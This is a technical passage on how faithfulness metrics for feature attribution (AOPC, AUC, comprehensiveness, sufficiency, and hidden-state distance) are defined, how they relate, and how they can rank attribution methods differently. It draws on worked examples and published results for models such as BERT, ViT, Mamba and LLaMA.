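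DeYoung and colleagues' percentage bins also change the weighting. Four of their five cuts (1%, 5%, 10% and 20%) fall in the first fifth of the curve, so that part determines most of the score. With evenly spaced steps, it would determine only a fifth. The number of tokens in each bin also depends on the length of the text. They report that their film reviews average 774 tokens, so the top 1% is about eight tokens. Their e-SNLI examples, which test whether one sentence follows from another, average 16 tokens. The top 1% is then 0.16 of a token and the top 5% is 0.8, so the result depends on how the software rounds.

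Another choice is whether to keep the sign of each drop. In the six-word review, taking absolute values raises the average LeRF drop from 0.025 to 0.108, because the increases after removing "dull" now count as drops. The MoRF score doesn't change, since the probability never rose above its starting value in that order. Absolute values suit an attribution that indicates only that a token matters, whichever way it pushes the output. If an attribution has positive and negative scores, the test should also check the direction of each token's effect, which absolute values discard.

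Some papers reverse the sign. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) measures the change in the log-probability of the correct next token after replacing the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros, so a more negative AOPC is better. With the language model LLaMA-3.2 1B on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, random removal scored −0.26, Integrated Gradients −1.19 and two of the paper's own methods −1.32.

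Their scale is also unclear. They combine the three cuts with the trapezoidal rule, which gives a sixth of the weight to the 5% cut, half to the 10% cut and a third to the 20% cut. The printed formula does not divide by the width of the range, although the caption of their results describes an average. If −1.32 is an average, the token's probability fell to about 27% of its original value. If it is an undivided area with the cuts written as fractions, the average change in log-probability was about −8.8, and the probability fell almost to zero. The methods rank the same either way, but a reader cannot tell how large the effect was.

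### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

In their simplest form, comprehensiveness and sufficiency each use one cut. Let $R$ be the set of tokens that an explanation selects, such as the top $k$ in an attribution, and let $x_{\setminus R}$ and $x_R$ be the input without those tokens and with only those tokens. Shanklin and colleagues write the two measures in essentially this form:

$$\text{COMP} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{SUFF} = f(x) - f(x_R)$$

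If $R$ contains the top two inputs of the linear model, comprehensiveness is 0.7 and sufficiency is 0.3. In this model the two always add up to 1.0, the difference between the intact output and the output with all inputs removed, so any selection that does better on one also does better on the other. The two measures can rank explanations in opposite orders only when tokens interact.

With a single cut, the experimenter has to choose $k$, so many papers average over several cuts. Edin and colleagues average over all of them. Comprehensiveness is then AOPC in the MoRF order (0.75 in the example), and sufficiency is AOPC in the LeRF order (0.50). Keeping the top $k$ tokens is the same as removing the other $N - k$, so sufficiency at each cut is one of the LeRF drops.

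The score also depends on which endpoints are included. Suppose an experimenter keeps the top one, two, three and then all four inputs. The drops are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and their average is 0.25. Edin's version gives 0.50 because it includes the empty input instead of the intact one. This difference is the same for every attribution of a given output, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

DeYoung's bins can affect the sufficiency score. They keep between 1% and 50% of the tokens, so the score covers only the second half of the LeRF curve, where 50% to 99% of the tokens have been removed. An attribution that ranks a few important tokens near the very bottom does badly at the start of the curve. Edin's version penalises this directly, while DeYoung's measures only how much those tokens still matter once at least half the text is gone.

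### When AOPC and AUC agree

AUC summarises the model's output rather than the drop in output. For the pixel-flipping test, *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (Maess, Montavon and colleagues, 2025) plots the output as pixels are removed from most to least relevant, and treats a smaller area under the curve as a sign of a better explanation.

The connection with AOPC takes one line of algebra. If $y_i$ is the output after $i$ removals, then

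$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f(x) - y_i\right) = f(x) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

The last term is the mean height of the curve, which is its AUC on an evenly spaced axis from 0 to 1. For the linear model in the MoRF order, the heights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Their mean is 0.25, so the AOPC is 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75. Since $f(x)$ is the same for every attribution of one output, the attribution with the highest AOPC must have the lowest AUC.

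This also holds for averages over a dataset, provided that every method explains the same inputs. It can fail if the experimenter first divides each curve by its starting value, because inputs on which the model was less confident then count for more in the AUC than in the AOPC.

Calculating AUC by the trapezoidal rule adds $(y_0 - y_N)/2N$ to the mean height, where $y_0$ is the intact output. This doesn't change the ranking of methods when the test removes every token, because $y_N$ is then the output for an empty input, which is the same for all methods. If the test stops early, $y_N$ differs between methods, and two methods with close scores can swap ranks.

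Ju and colleagues' results fit this account. They fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, and compared three attribution methods. Leave-one-out deletes each word in turn, Marg averages over likely substitutes for the word, and HEDGE repeatedly splits the text into smaller spans. Both tests altered 20% of the words.

| Method | AOPC, deleting words | AUC, deleting words | AOPC, substituting words | AUC, substituting words |
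|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.526 | 0.378 | 0.666 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.588 | 0.391 | 0.617 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.638 | 0.324 | 0.702 |

For each removal operator, AOPC and AUC rank the three methods in the same order, but the top method differs between operators. The identity does not hold exactly for these scores. If both used the same steps, they would add up to the model's average starting probability, which cannot exceed 1, but for HEDGE with deleted words they add up to 1.104. This would be expected if AOPC is computed from the final cut alone and AUC from the whole curve up to it.

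Using absolute drops can make AOPC and AUC disagree even on one input. For example, a two-token text might have a starting output of 0.60 and an output of 0.30 after both tokens are removed. Attribution A ranks the supporting token first, so the output falls to 0.40 and then to 0.30. Attribution B ranks first a token that counted against the prediction, so the output rises to 0.95 before falling to 0.30. A has the smaller mean height (0.35 against 0.625) and the larger signed AOPC (0.25 against −0.025), so both measures favor A. With absolute drops, B has the larger AOPC (0.325 against 0.25).

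Plotting accuracy instead can rank attributions differently, because accuracy changes only when the predicted class changes. Suppose a two-class classifier labels two photographs correctly, each with a probability of 0.90. Removing the patches chosen by one attribution lowers both probabilities to 0.55, an average drop of 0.35, but accuracy stays at 100%. Removing those chosen by another lowers one probability to 0.45 and leaves the second unchanged. The average drop is only 0.225, but accuracy falls to 50%. The first attribution therefore scores better on AOPC, and the second scores better on the accuracy curve. Accuracy shows how many predictions depended on the removed patches, but it misses large drops in confidence that don't change the predicted class.

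A logarithmic scale makes less difference in practice. *Token Transformation Matters* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) scored nine attribution methods on two vision transformers, ViT-B and ViT-L, with both AOPC and log-odds. A logarithmic measure responds to proportional changes, so a fall from 0.02 to 0.002 can change it a lot while barely changing AOPC. On ViT-B, the two scores ranked all nine methods identically. On ViT-L, they disagreed about one pair. Transformer Attribution did better than GAE on AOPC (0.716 to 0.699, higher is better) but worse on log-odds (−5.541 to −5.601, lower is better). Both gaps are too small to show much about which method is more faithful.

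### Deletion, insertion and paired curves

The deletion and insertion scores from image research are also AUCs, but insertion matches LeRF exactly only if both calculations treat the endpoints alike. In the linear model, insertion produces outputs of 0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which are the LeRF outputs in reverse. The trapezoidal rule gives both curves an area of 0.625. A plain average that omits the starting point drops the 0 from insertion and the 1.0 from LeRF, giving 0.75 and 0.50.

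The table sets these scores beside the others, including positive and negative perturbation, which normally use accuracy.

| Score | What the test plots or averages | Order | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC | Drop in the output | MoRF | Higher |
| AOPC in Liu and colleagues | Change in log-probability | MoRF | More negative |
| Comprehensiveness | Drop without the top tokens | MoRF | Higher |
| Sufficiency | Drop with only the top tokens left | LeRF | Lower |
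| Deletion or pixel-flipping AUC | Output | MoRF | Lower |
| Insertion AUC | Output | Most relevant tokens added first | Higher |
| Positive perturbation AUC | Accuracy | MoRF | Lower |
| Negative perturbation AUC | Accuracy | LeRF | Higher |
| Area between the curves | LeRF output minus MoRF output | Both | Higher |

Papers sometimes misstate whether a higher or lower score is better. In *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024) report two text tests and state in the caption that lower is better for the first and higher is better for the second, but they mark the best scores and discuss the results by the opposite rule. Ju and colleagues also ran a version of their test that pads the unimportant words, and marked a higher AOPC as better. But their formula defines AOPC as a drop in probability, which should be small when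 only unimportant words are padded. The values they report, between 0.928 and 0.978, probably measure the probability that remained.

The area between the curves is calculated with the same subtraction as symmetric relevance gain. It also equals the MoRF AOPC minus the LeRF AOPC, so the linear model scores 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25.

In a linear model, the subtraction adds no information, because the AOPC of any ranking and that of its reverse always add up to $(N+1)/N$ times the total drop, which is 1.25 in the example. Either score is therefore enough to calculate the other and the area between the two curves. The second curve becomes informative when tokens interact, because removing a token early can then have quite a different effect from removing it late.

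Wu and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, show that one curve can mislead. LRP scored 72.62 in the negative test, the second-highest of nine methods, but its 72.14 in the positive test was the worst of the nine. The difference between its two scores is only 0.48, compared with 37.76 for Wu's own method. ATTCAT, an attention-based method, scored 41.78 in the negative test and 42.66 in the positive one, so its ranking was slightly worse than an uninformative one.

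The choice among these summaries often matters little when researchers compare many methods. Saifullah and colleagues tested 13 attribution methods on four models and eight document datasets, and found similar rankings under AOPC, the area between the curves and sufficiency. Occlusion ranked as the most faithful method overall. But their tests replaced features with the same values that Occlusion used to compute its scores, which probably gave it an advantage. All three summaries come from the same kind of removal, so their agreement cannot correct for that advantage.

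The same study also summarized the curve by monotonicity, which is 1 if the curve never moves in the wrong direction and 0 otherwise. Slight noise was enough to produce a 0, and most explanations scored 0, so the measure could not separate the methods. Averages such as AOPC avoid this problem because a small bump in the curve changes the score only slightly.

### Where the curve stops

The range of removals can change the winner even when everything else stays the same. Suppose a text has ten tokens, the intact output is 0.90, and the output for a fully masked text is 0.10. Two attributions produce these invented MoRF curves:

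| Tokens removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 to 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, attribution A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Output, attribution B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Over the first 20% of removals, A has an AOPC of 0.45 and B has 0.15. Over the full range, A has 0.52 and B has 0.66. B overtakes A between the fourth and fifth removals. A puts one important token first but leaves another until the end, and that token alone keeps the output at 0.40 until it is removed. B starts with weaker tokens but has removed all the important ones after four steps. A is more useful to someone who will look at only two words, and B is more useful to someone who wants to know everything the prediction depended on.

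Published tests cover very different parts of the curve.

| Test | Removals that enter the score |
|---|---|
| Samek and colleagues | 100 steps, up to 15.7% of the image |
| Ju and colleagues | Up to 20% of the words |
| Liu and colleagues | 5%, 10% and 20% of the tokens |
| DeYoung and colleagues | 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens |
| Wolf and colleagues | 10% to 90% of the pixels |
| Saifullah and colleagues | Steps of 1%, up to 100% |
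| Edin and colleagues | Every token, one at a time |

Samek and colleagues justify stopping early by arguing that the order of irrelevant regions is unimportant. This is sensible when people use the map to find the main evidence. They also plotted AOPC against the number of removals, so readers can see whether one method's lead over another lasts. On one set of scene photographs, for example, they describe gradient-based maps as clearly better than random "at least initially", a qualification that a single score would not show.

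A range that starts late can also miss differences at the top of the ranking. Wolf and colleagues' range begins at 10%, or about 20 of a vision transformer's 196 patches for a 224 × 224 image, so an attribution that ranks the decisive patch first can get the same score as one that ranks it twentieth. In a long range, differences at the top make up a small share of the average because most steps come after the model has lost the evidence it needed.

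*Convolutional Neural Network Interpretability with General Pattern Theory* (2021) reports a related effect, in which AOPC rose over the first 10 to 20 perturbations and then fell. The paper attributes the fall to later pixels mattering less, so that their small gaps dilute the large early ones when the formula divides by $L + 1$. This cannot fully explain the fall if the removals were cumulative, because removing an unimportant pixel leaves the total drop about the same, and a running average falls only when the newest value is below the average so far. Either the output partly recovered as more pixels were removed, or the gaps were not cumulative. If the output recovered, the fall in AOPC is a sign that the altered images had started to affect the model in unexpected ways, which is worth investigating before comparing methods on that part of the curve.

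For most purposes, it is safest to publish the whole curve along with scores for a short range and the full range. The choice of range doesn't matter if a method leads in both, but if it leads in only one, researchers should say which and explain why that range suits the intended use.

### Attribution scores for Mamba on ImageNet

Wolf and colleagues used positive and negative perturbation to test attributions for Mamba, a type of network that passes information along a sequence through a running state instead of using attention. They rewrote its layers as matrices that set how strongly each position draws on the others, which let them apply attribution methods designed for attention. An earlier version by Ali and colleagues covered only the core of each layer, and Wolf and colleagues extended it to the gate, short convolution and other parts.

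The tests compared three methods on small vision models, using the ImageNet validation images. Raw attention uses the attention matrices directly, and rollout combines them across layers. The third method, which the paper calls Attribution, has separate versions for Mamba and transformers. Each score is the area under the accuracy curve for the predicted class, in percent.

| Test and method | Mamba, earlier version | Mamba, new version | Transformer |
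|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (lower is better): raw attention | 17.3 | 13.3 | 20.7 |
| Positive: rollout | 18.8 | 12.8 | 20.6 |
| Positive: Attribution | 16.6 | 11.4 | 15.4 |
| Negative (higher is better): raw attention | 34.0 | 47.7 | 40.8 |
| Negative: rollout | 41.9 | 50.0 | 43.5 |
| Negative: Attribution | 39.6 | 51.3 | 48.1 |

The two Mamba columns show results for the same network, so they can be compared directly. The new version is better in every row. With the Attribution method, the gap between the negative and positive scores grew from 23.0 to 40.0. Improvement in both masking orders is much stronger evidence than improvement in one, because a change that only made the model more fragile or more robust to masking would have moved both scores in the same direction.

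The earlier version also gives different results for the two orders. Attribution did better than rollout in the positive test (16.6 against 18.8) but worse in the negative test (39.6 against 41.9). The gap between the two curves was 23.0 for attribution and 23.1 for rollout, so the choice between these methods depended almost entirely on which end of the ranking the test started from.

Wolf and colleagues also point out that the new Mamba attributions scored better than those for the transformer. That comparison is much weaker because the two models may lose accuracy at different rates under any removal order, and their best and worst possible scores differ. Mamba's lower positive score could mean that its attributions are more accurate, or only that Mamba is more sensitive to missing pixels. Its higher negative score counts against the second explanation, but we can't tell how large any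 real advantage is without each model's best and worst possible scores or a random baseline.

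## Measuring change in the hidden state

AOPC and AUC usually track the probability of one class, but some attribution methods, such as Attention Rollout, do not explain any particular class. *TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) tests such methods by masking tokens and measuring how far the final hidden state moves. This hidden-state distance (HS-MSE) captures changes that do not show up in a single probability, but it also counts changes that have no effect on the output.

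### Definition and purpose

Let $h(x)$ be the final hidden state for input $x$, a list of $D$ numbers, and let $S$ be the set of removed tokens. Then

$$\text{HS-MSE}(S) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}\left(h_k(x) - h_k(x_{\setminus S})\right)^2$$

Here $h$ is the final state of the CLS token in a classifier such as BERT or ViT, and the final state at the last position in a model that generates text. The score is the area under the HS-MSE curve, which starts at zero and is never negative. A larger area is better in the MoRF order, and a smaller one is better in the LeRF order.

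The main reason to use HS-MSE is that it doesn't require choosing a class. An output test follows one class and favours attributions that target it. In the breast-scan experiment by Poolpol and colleagues, for instance, Grad-CAM lost much of its lead once they averaged its maps over the three classes.

HS-MSE also responds when a probability is too close to 1 to move much. If removing a token lowers a logit from 10 to 6 in a two-class model whose other logit is 0, the probability falls only from 0.99995 to 0.998, although the evidence for the class is much weaker. Plotting the logit would also show this drop. HS-MSE also works on a pretrained model that has no classification layer yet.

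### Earlier measures of internal change

In *Perturbed Masking*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) had compared hidden states before and after masking to study what BERT had learned about grammar. To measure how much word $j$ affects word $i$, they masked word $i$ and recorded the hidden state at its position, then masked word $j$ as well and recorded that state again. They defined the impact of $j$ on $i$ as the Euclidean distance between the two states. As an alternative, they used the change in the probability that BERT gave to the original word $i$.

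They then built a grammatical tree from each set of impacts, attaching every word to the word it seemed to depend on. The table gives the percentage of words attached correctly on two sets of sentences.

| Source of the tree | WSJ10 (short newspaper sentences) | PUD |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state distance | 58.6 | 41.7 |
| Change in probability | 52.7 | 34.1 |
| Always attach to the next word | 49.5 | 35.0 |
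| Hidden-state distance in an untrained BERT | 16.9 | 10.2 |

On PUD, the change in probability did slightly worse than always choosing the next word, while the hidden-state distance did clearly better. So the hidden state contains information about relations between words that the probability of a single word does not show, which is a good reason to measure distance when studying grammar. This result does not show whether a word that moves the hidden state also affects a classifier's decision.

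Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, measured squared distance in the logits, one step after the hidden state. They replaced tokens with the unknown-word token, starting with those whose scores were closest to zero, and calculated the area under the curve of $(y_0 - y_t)^2$, which they call AU-MSE. Here $y_0$ is the logit output for the intact input and $y_t$ is the output after $t$ replacement steps. A lower AU-MSE is better, because replacing unimportant tokens should change the logits little. Some of their results follow, for short and long film reviews and for handwritten digits divided into small regions.

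| Method | SST-2 (short reviews) | IMDB (long reviews) | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 3.97 | 2.16 | 69.82 |
| Attention Rollout | 2.43 | 1.04 | 115.2 |
| Gradient × Input | 2.10 | 0.87 | 18.06 |
| Their version of LRP | 1.56 | 0.65 | 17.49 |

Their version of LRP treats the attention weights and the divisor in each normalisation layer as constants, then applies Gradient × Input. It had the lowest error on all nine datasets.

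On the digits, Rollout did far worse than a random order by AU-MSE but slightly better than random in a second test (0.358 against 0.324, where higher is better). The second test started from an empty input, added the top-ranked regions first and tracked the probability of the correct class. Because Rollout's scores are never negative, the two tests use the same partial images in opposite orders, so the disagreement must come mainly from what they measure. A rise in confidence worsens the squared-error score, as a fall does, but improves the probability score.

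AU-MSE is still used on newer models. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) applied it to LLaMA models. Scores ranged from about 4 for Tiny-LLaMA on film reviews to 69 for LLaMA-3 8B on multiple-choice questions. They propose a form of LRP that also assigns relevance to token positions, and report that it reduces AU-MSE by 51.41% on Tiny-LLaMA when tokens are added back to an empty input. Their table gives 8.065 for the earlier method and 4.915 for theirs, a reduction of 39%. The 51.41% figure matches a variant that uses only the positional relevance, which scored 3.918. In the removal test on the same model, the full method did slightly worse than the earlier one (4.082 against 4.030).

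Hidden-state distance can also be used to compute attributions. *Value Zeroing*, a method from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), does this within one layer at a time. Attention gives each position a weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. Value Zeroing sets the value vector of token $j$ to zero, leaves the attention weights unchanged, and recomputes the layer's output at position $i$. The attribution is the cosine distance between the old and new outputs (one minus the cosine of the angle between them).

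The paper argues against removing the token from the layer's input, because that would also change the attention weights among the remaining tokens. An HS-MSE test does remove the token from the input, so the distance it measures includes this change in attention. That is reasonable for a test of the whole model, because the change is part of how the model responds to a missing token.

The same paper compares its scores with changes in the output. It replaces one word at a time in sentences that test grammatical agreement, such as "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", and records the drop in the probability of the correct verb form. Value Zeroing scores, combined across layers, had a rank correlation with these drops of 0.26 in the pretrained BERT and 0.31 after fine-tuning, compared with −0.10 and −0.07 for raw attention. The Value Zeroing correlations are the highest the paper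 reports, but they are still modest. Some of the weakness may come from the rollout calculation used to combine layers rather than from the distances themselves.

### A token that moves the state but not the output

A small example shows how the two kinds of measure can give different results. Suppose a two-class model has a hidden state of two numbers, to which three tokens contribute (0, 3), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0). The hidden state is their sum, (1.5, 3). The readout for "positive" is (2, 0), so the logit is 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 3 = 3. With the other logit fixed at 0, the probability of "positive" is 0.95.

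| Token removed | Remaining state | HS-MSE | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.5, 3) | 0 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 1 | (1.5, 0) | 4.5 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 2 | (0.5, 3) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 3 | (1, 3) | 0.125 | 2 | 0.88 |

Removing token 1 causes by far the largest change in the hidden state, but the output stays the same because the readout gives the second number a weight of zero. Removing token 2 produces only a ninth of the HS-MSE but cuts the probability by 0.22.

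The two measures also rank attributions differently by area score. An attribution that ranks the tokens 1, 2, 3 does better on mean HS-MSE over the three removals, scoring 5.04 against 2.42 for one that ranks them 2, 3, 1. The second attribution does better on AOPC, the average drop in probability, scoring 0.38 against 0.22.

Both measures are valid here. If a second classifier used the same hidden state to identify the topic of the text, with a readout of (0, 1), only token 1 would affect its output. HS-MSE is useful for finding what shaped the representation as a whole, but it is a poor guide to why this model predicted "positive".

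The difference matters more when a model has fewer classes. A linear two-class readout responds to movement along only one direction in BERT-base's 768-dimensional hidden state. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 readout vectors, so almost any movement changes the logit of some class. HS-MSE should therefore be easier to connect to the output in an ImageNet model than in a sentiment classifier.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, give a formula for this effect and measured its parts in real language models. If $\Delta h$ is the change in the final hidden state and $v$ is the difference between the readout vectors for two answers, the change in the log-odds of those answers is

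$$\Delta \ell = \lVert \Delta h \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert \cos(\Delta h, v)$$

The readout length $\lVert v \rVert$ is fixed for a given model and task, but the shift varies in size and direction. HS-MSE measures only the size of the shift, not its direction.

One experiment removed one sentence at a time from BoolQ prompts, which contain a passage and a yes/no question about it. Most cosines between the resulting change in the hidden state and the direction that decides the answer were close to zero, and the largest were about 0.4. Because HS-MSE uses squared lengths, only 16% of the HS-MSE comes from movement along that direction when the cosine is 0.4. For most removals the share was much smaller.

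They also checked whether the size of the shift in one model predicted the size of the output change in another. The median squared correlation was 0.108, and it rose to 0.425 when they removed only sentences from the passage. The difference may arise because removing an instruction can move the hidden state a long way without favouring either answer. A comparison within a single model would test HS-MSE more directly, since two models can also differ for other reasons.

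At an earlier layer, hidden-state distance would probably be an even poorer guide to the change in output. In the five open models that Chlenski and colleagues followed layer by layer, the shift in the hidden state reached roughly its full size within the first tenth of the layers. Its effect on the log-odds stayed small through the first half of the layers and grew by a factor of ten to a hundred over the last 30%, mainly because the shift became better aligned with the readout.

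### Contributions that cancel

An HS-MSE curve can fall as more tokens are removed. Suppose the example has a fourth token that contributes (0, −3). The intact state is now (1.5, 0), because tokens 1 and 4 cancel. Removing token 1 changes the state to (1.5, −3), for an HS-MSE of 4.5. Removing token 4 as well returns the state to (1.5, 0) and HS-MSE to zero.

Removing either of these tokens alone has a large effect, but removing both has none. The curve therefore stays high from the removal of the first token until the removal of the second, which is only one step if the ranking places them next to each other. The area under the curve depends partly on how far apart the attribution ranks the two tokens. In a transformer, removing one token also changes what the others contribute, so real curves can fall for this reason as well.

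### What a small distance guarantees

HS-MSE does place a limit on how much the output can change. The logit of class $c$ is $w_c \cdot h$ plus a constant, where $w_c$ is the readout vector for that class. The constant drops out when we subtract one logit from the other, leaving

$$|\Delta z_c| = |w_c \cdot \Delta h| \le \lVert w_c \rVert \, \lVert \Delta h \rVert = \lVert w_c \rVert \sqrt{D \times \text{HS-MSE}}$$

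The inequality holds because the dot product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths. In the example, the readout has length 2. Removing token 2 moves the state by 1, so the logit can change by at most 2, and it does change by 2 because the state moves along the readout. Removing token 1 moves the state by 3, so the limit is 6, but the logit does not change.

If removing some tokens barely changes the hidden state, those tokens cannot matter much to the output in that test, but a large change doesn't show whether they matter.

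The same reasoning shows when the prediction cannot change. If class $a$ leads class $b$ by a margin $m$, the state must move at least $m / \lVert w_a - w_b \rVert$ before $b$ can overtake $a$. In the example, the margin is 3 and $\lVert w_a - w_b \rVert$ is 2, so "positive" stays in the lead if the state moves less than 1.5, which corresponds to an HS-MSE below 1.125. Removing tokens 2 and 3 together gives an HS-MSE of exactly 1.125, and the two classes tie.

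When the hidden state has hundreds of dimensions, HS-MSE must be very small for the guarantee to be useful. For a hidden state of 768 numbers, an HS-MSE of 0.1 corresponds to a distance of about 8.8. A readout vector of length 1 could then change its logit by that much, which is enough to reverse almost any prediction. To guarantee a change of less than 0.1, HS-MSE would have to be below about 0.000013. Many BERT classifiers put a small layer between the CLS state and the readout, and the limit must then account for the most that this layer can amplify a change.

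### The units of the hidden state

The scale of a hidden state is arbitrary, because rescaling the readout can cancel any change to it. If we multiply the state in the example by 10, to (15, 30), and the readout by 0.1, to (0.2, 0), the logit is still 3 and the model gives the same output for every input. But HS-MSE becomes 100 times larger, rising to 450 for token 1 and 50 for token 2.

Multiplying every score in a model by the same factor does not change the ranking of its attributions. But the factor can differ between models, so an HS-MSE of 3.7 in one model is not evidence of a larger effect than 0.2 in another.

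Rescaling only one dimension can also change the ranking. Suppose we multiply the first number of the state by 10 and divide the first readout weight by 10. The three tokens now contribute (0, 3), (10, 0) and (5, 0), the readout is (0.2, 0), and the model still computes the same function. HS-MSE is now 4.5 for token 1, 50 for token 2 and 12.5 for token 3, so token 1 drops from first place to last.

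A similar problem arises inside trained models. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, note that a few dimensions of transformer representations have disproportionately large values, which dominate distances based on squared differences. Suppose one of 768 dimensions changes by 10 and the others by 0.1 each. That one dimension accounts for 93% of HS-MSE but only 12% of the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute changes, which Ferrando and colleagues use for their attribution method. Manhattan distance still depends on the units of each dimension.

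Cosine distance solves part of the problem, because multiplying the whole state by 10 does not change any angles. But in the original example, removing token 1 gives a cosine distance of 0.55 and removing token 2 gives 0.04, so the token with no effect on the output still ranks first.

AU-MSE avoids both kinds of rescaling because it measures the change in all the logits, which stay the same when the readout offsets a change of units. Because it includes every logit, it needs no target class. It also does not count hidden-state movement that leaves all the logits unchanged. A smaller flaw is that adding 2 to every logit produces a squared error of 4 per logit, even though the probabilities stay the same. Subtracting the average logit first would remove this error. For most tests of class-independent attributions on a model with a readout, AU-MSE seems a better choice than HS-MSE.

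### Before or after the final normalisation

Many transformers normalise the final hidden state before the readout, so HS-MSE depends on whether it is measured before or after this step. RMSNorm, a common type, divides the state by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each dimension by a learned gain. If both the original and perturbed states become ten times larger before this step, the division keeps the model's outputs the same, but HS-MSE measured before the step rises by a factor of 100.

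Measuring after normalisation removes this problem. If all the gains are 1, every normalised state has the same length, and HS-MSE equals twice the cosine distance. But real gains differ between dimensions, and the readout can offset them. Multiplying one gain by ten and dividing the matching readout weights by ten changes HS-MSE but not the model's outputs, so the ranking reversal in the previous example can still occur.

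Normalisation also affects which tokens influence the output. Without it, removing token 1 from the state (1.5, 3) left the output unchanged. With RMSNorm and gains of 1, the intact state becomes (0.63, 1.26), which gives a logit of 1.26 and a probability of 0.78. Removing token 1 changes the normalised state to (1.41, 0), which raises the logit to 2.83 and the probability to 0.94. Token 1 has no direct effect on the logit, but it takes up part of the state's fixed length, so removing it leaves more of that length for the other two tokens.

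Chlenski and colleagues separated these direct and indirect effects in Qwen and Llama models. The indirect effect was between 6.0% and 16.2% as large as the direct one and opposed it in about half of the cases. The indirect effect is therefore usually a minor correction, but because of it, the limit on the logit applies only to distances measured after normalisation. Atad and colleagues refer to "the last hidden-state" without specifying whether they mean before or after normalisation.

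### TensorLens on classifiers

Atad and colleagues used HS-MSE to test a new way of describing a transformer. In any single run, much of a transformer's computation multiplies vectors by numbers that depend on the input: the attention weights, the divisors in the normalisation layers, and the ratio of each activation function's output to its input. If we hold these numbers at their values from that run, the entire network becomes a linear map that reproduces the original final state exactly, apart from constant terms. This extends the method of Ali and colleagues, who froze the attention weights and normalisation divisors but not the activation ratios.

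The map contains a block of $D \times D$ numbers for each pair of input token and output position. Multiplying the block for token $j$ by that token's input vector gives its contribution $c_j$ to the final state. Atad and colleagues turn the blocks into token scores in three ways:

- Norm uses the size of the block and does not involve the token's input vector.
- In+Out is the dot product $c_j \cdot h$ of the contribution and the final state.
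- In+Class is the dot product $w_c \cdot c_j$ of the contribution and the readout vector for a chosen class.

They also prove an upper limit on the error from applying the frozen map to an altered input. The limit is the size of the map times the size of the alteration, plus the actual change in the model's final states. Always predicting no change would give an error equal to the second term alone, which is never larger than the limit. The limit is therefore little help in judging whether the frozen map predicts the effect of masking tokens, which has to be tested by experiment.

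The experiments masked from 0% to 30% of the tokens, starting with those that scored highest. The scores from the eight baselines don't depend on the class. Each baseline pairs one of four measures of attention within a layer with one of two ways of combining layers, either multiplying the matrices, as in Rollout, or averaging them. The first measure uses raw attention weights. The second adds the size of the value vectors, the third adds the residual connection and first normalisation, and the fourth, called GlobEnc, adds the second normalisation.

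The main text describes the score as the area under the model's accuracy curve, which should fall quickly if the attribution is good. The figures plot HS-MSE instead, and according to their captions, higher values are better. The scores make sense only as areas under the HS-MSE curve, because otherwise the tensor method would be the worst in the comparison.

| Model and data | In+Out | Norm | Best baseline |
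|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Base, ImageNet | over 0.82 | 0.66 | under 0.6 |
| BERT-Base, film reviews | over 0.158 | 0.101 | under 0.09 |
| ModernBERT-Base, film reviews | 0.112 | 0.081 | 0.077 |
| Gemma3-270M, film reviews | 0.049 | 0.029 | 0.024 |

DeiT is a vision transformer, and ModernBERT and Gemma3 are more recent text models that the researchers trained to classify sentiment. In+Out leads by a wide margin on every model, and by a factor of two on Gemma3. Norm also leads, but by only 0.004 on ModernBERT. On BERT and DeiT, the tensor scores led at every level of masking, so the result does not depend on where the curve stops.

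These results support the claim that the tensor method finds the tokens that change the final state most. They are weaker evidence about the models' decisions, especially for the three text models. Film-review sentiment has only two classes, so most directions in which the state can move have little or no effect on the answer. The comparison also does not include a random token order, so it is unclear how much better than chance the baselines were.

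### TensorLens on next-token prediction

Atad and colleagues report both HS-MSE and AOPC for three text-generating models, Pythia-1B, Pico-570M and Phi-1.5, on passages from Wikipedia. AOPC here is the absolute change in the probability of the token the model originally predicted. Higher scores are better on both measures. We can compare the two measures only in this part of the study.

| Model | Measure | Norm | In+Out | In+Class | Best averaging method | Best rollout method |
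|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | HS-MSE | 3.708 | 3.603 | 3.683 | 3.708 | 0.306 |
| Pythia | AOPC | 0.147 | 0.146 | 0.147 | 0.148 | 0.044 |
| Pico | HS-MSE | 0.222 | 0.223 | 0.220 | 0.225 | 0.090 |
| Pico | AOPC | 0.129 | 0.128 | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.067 |
| Phi | HS-MSE | 0.892 | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.934 | 0.079 |
| Phi | AOPC | 0.141 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.144 | 0.028 |

Both measures clearly separate the rollout methods from the others. The gap looks much larger in HS-MSE, at about twelve to one on Pythia compared with about three to one in AOPC, partly because HS-MSE squares the distance. A twelvefold difference in squared distance is roughly a 3.5-fold difference in distance.

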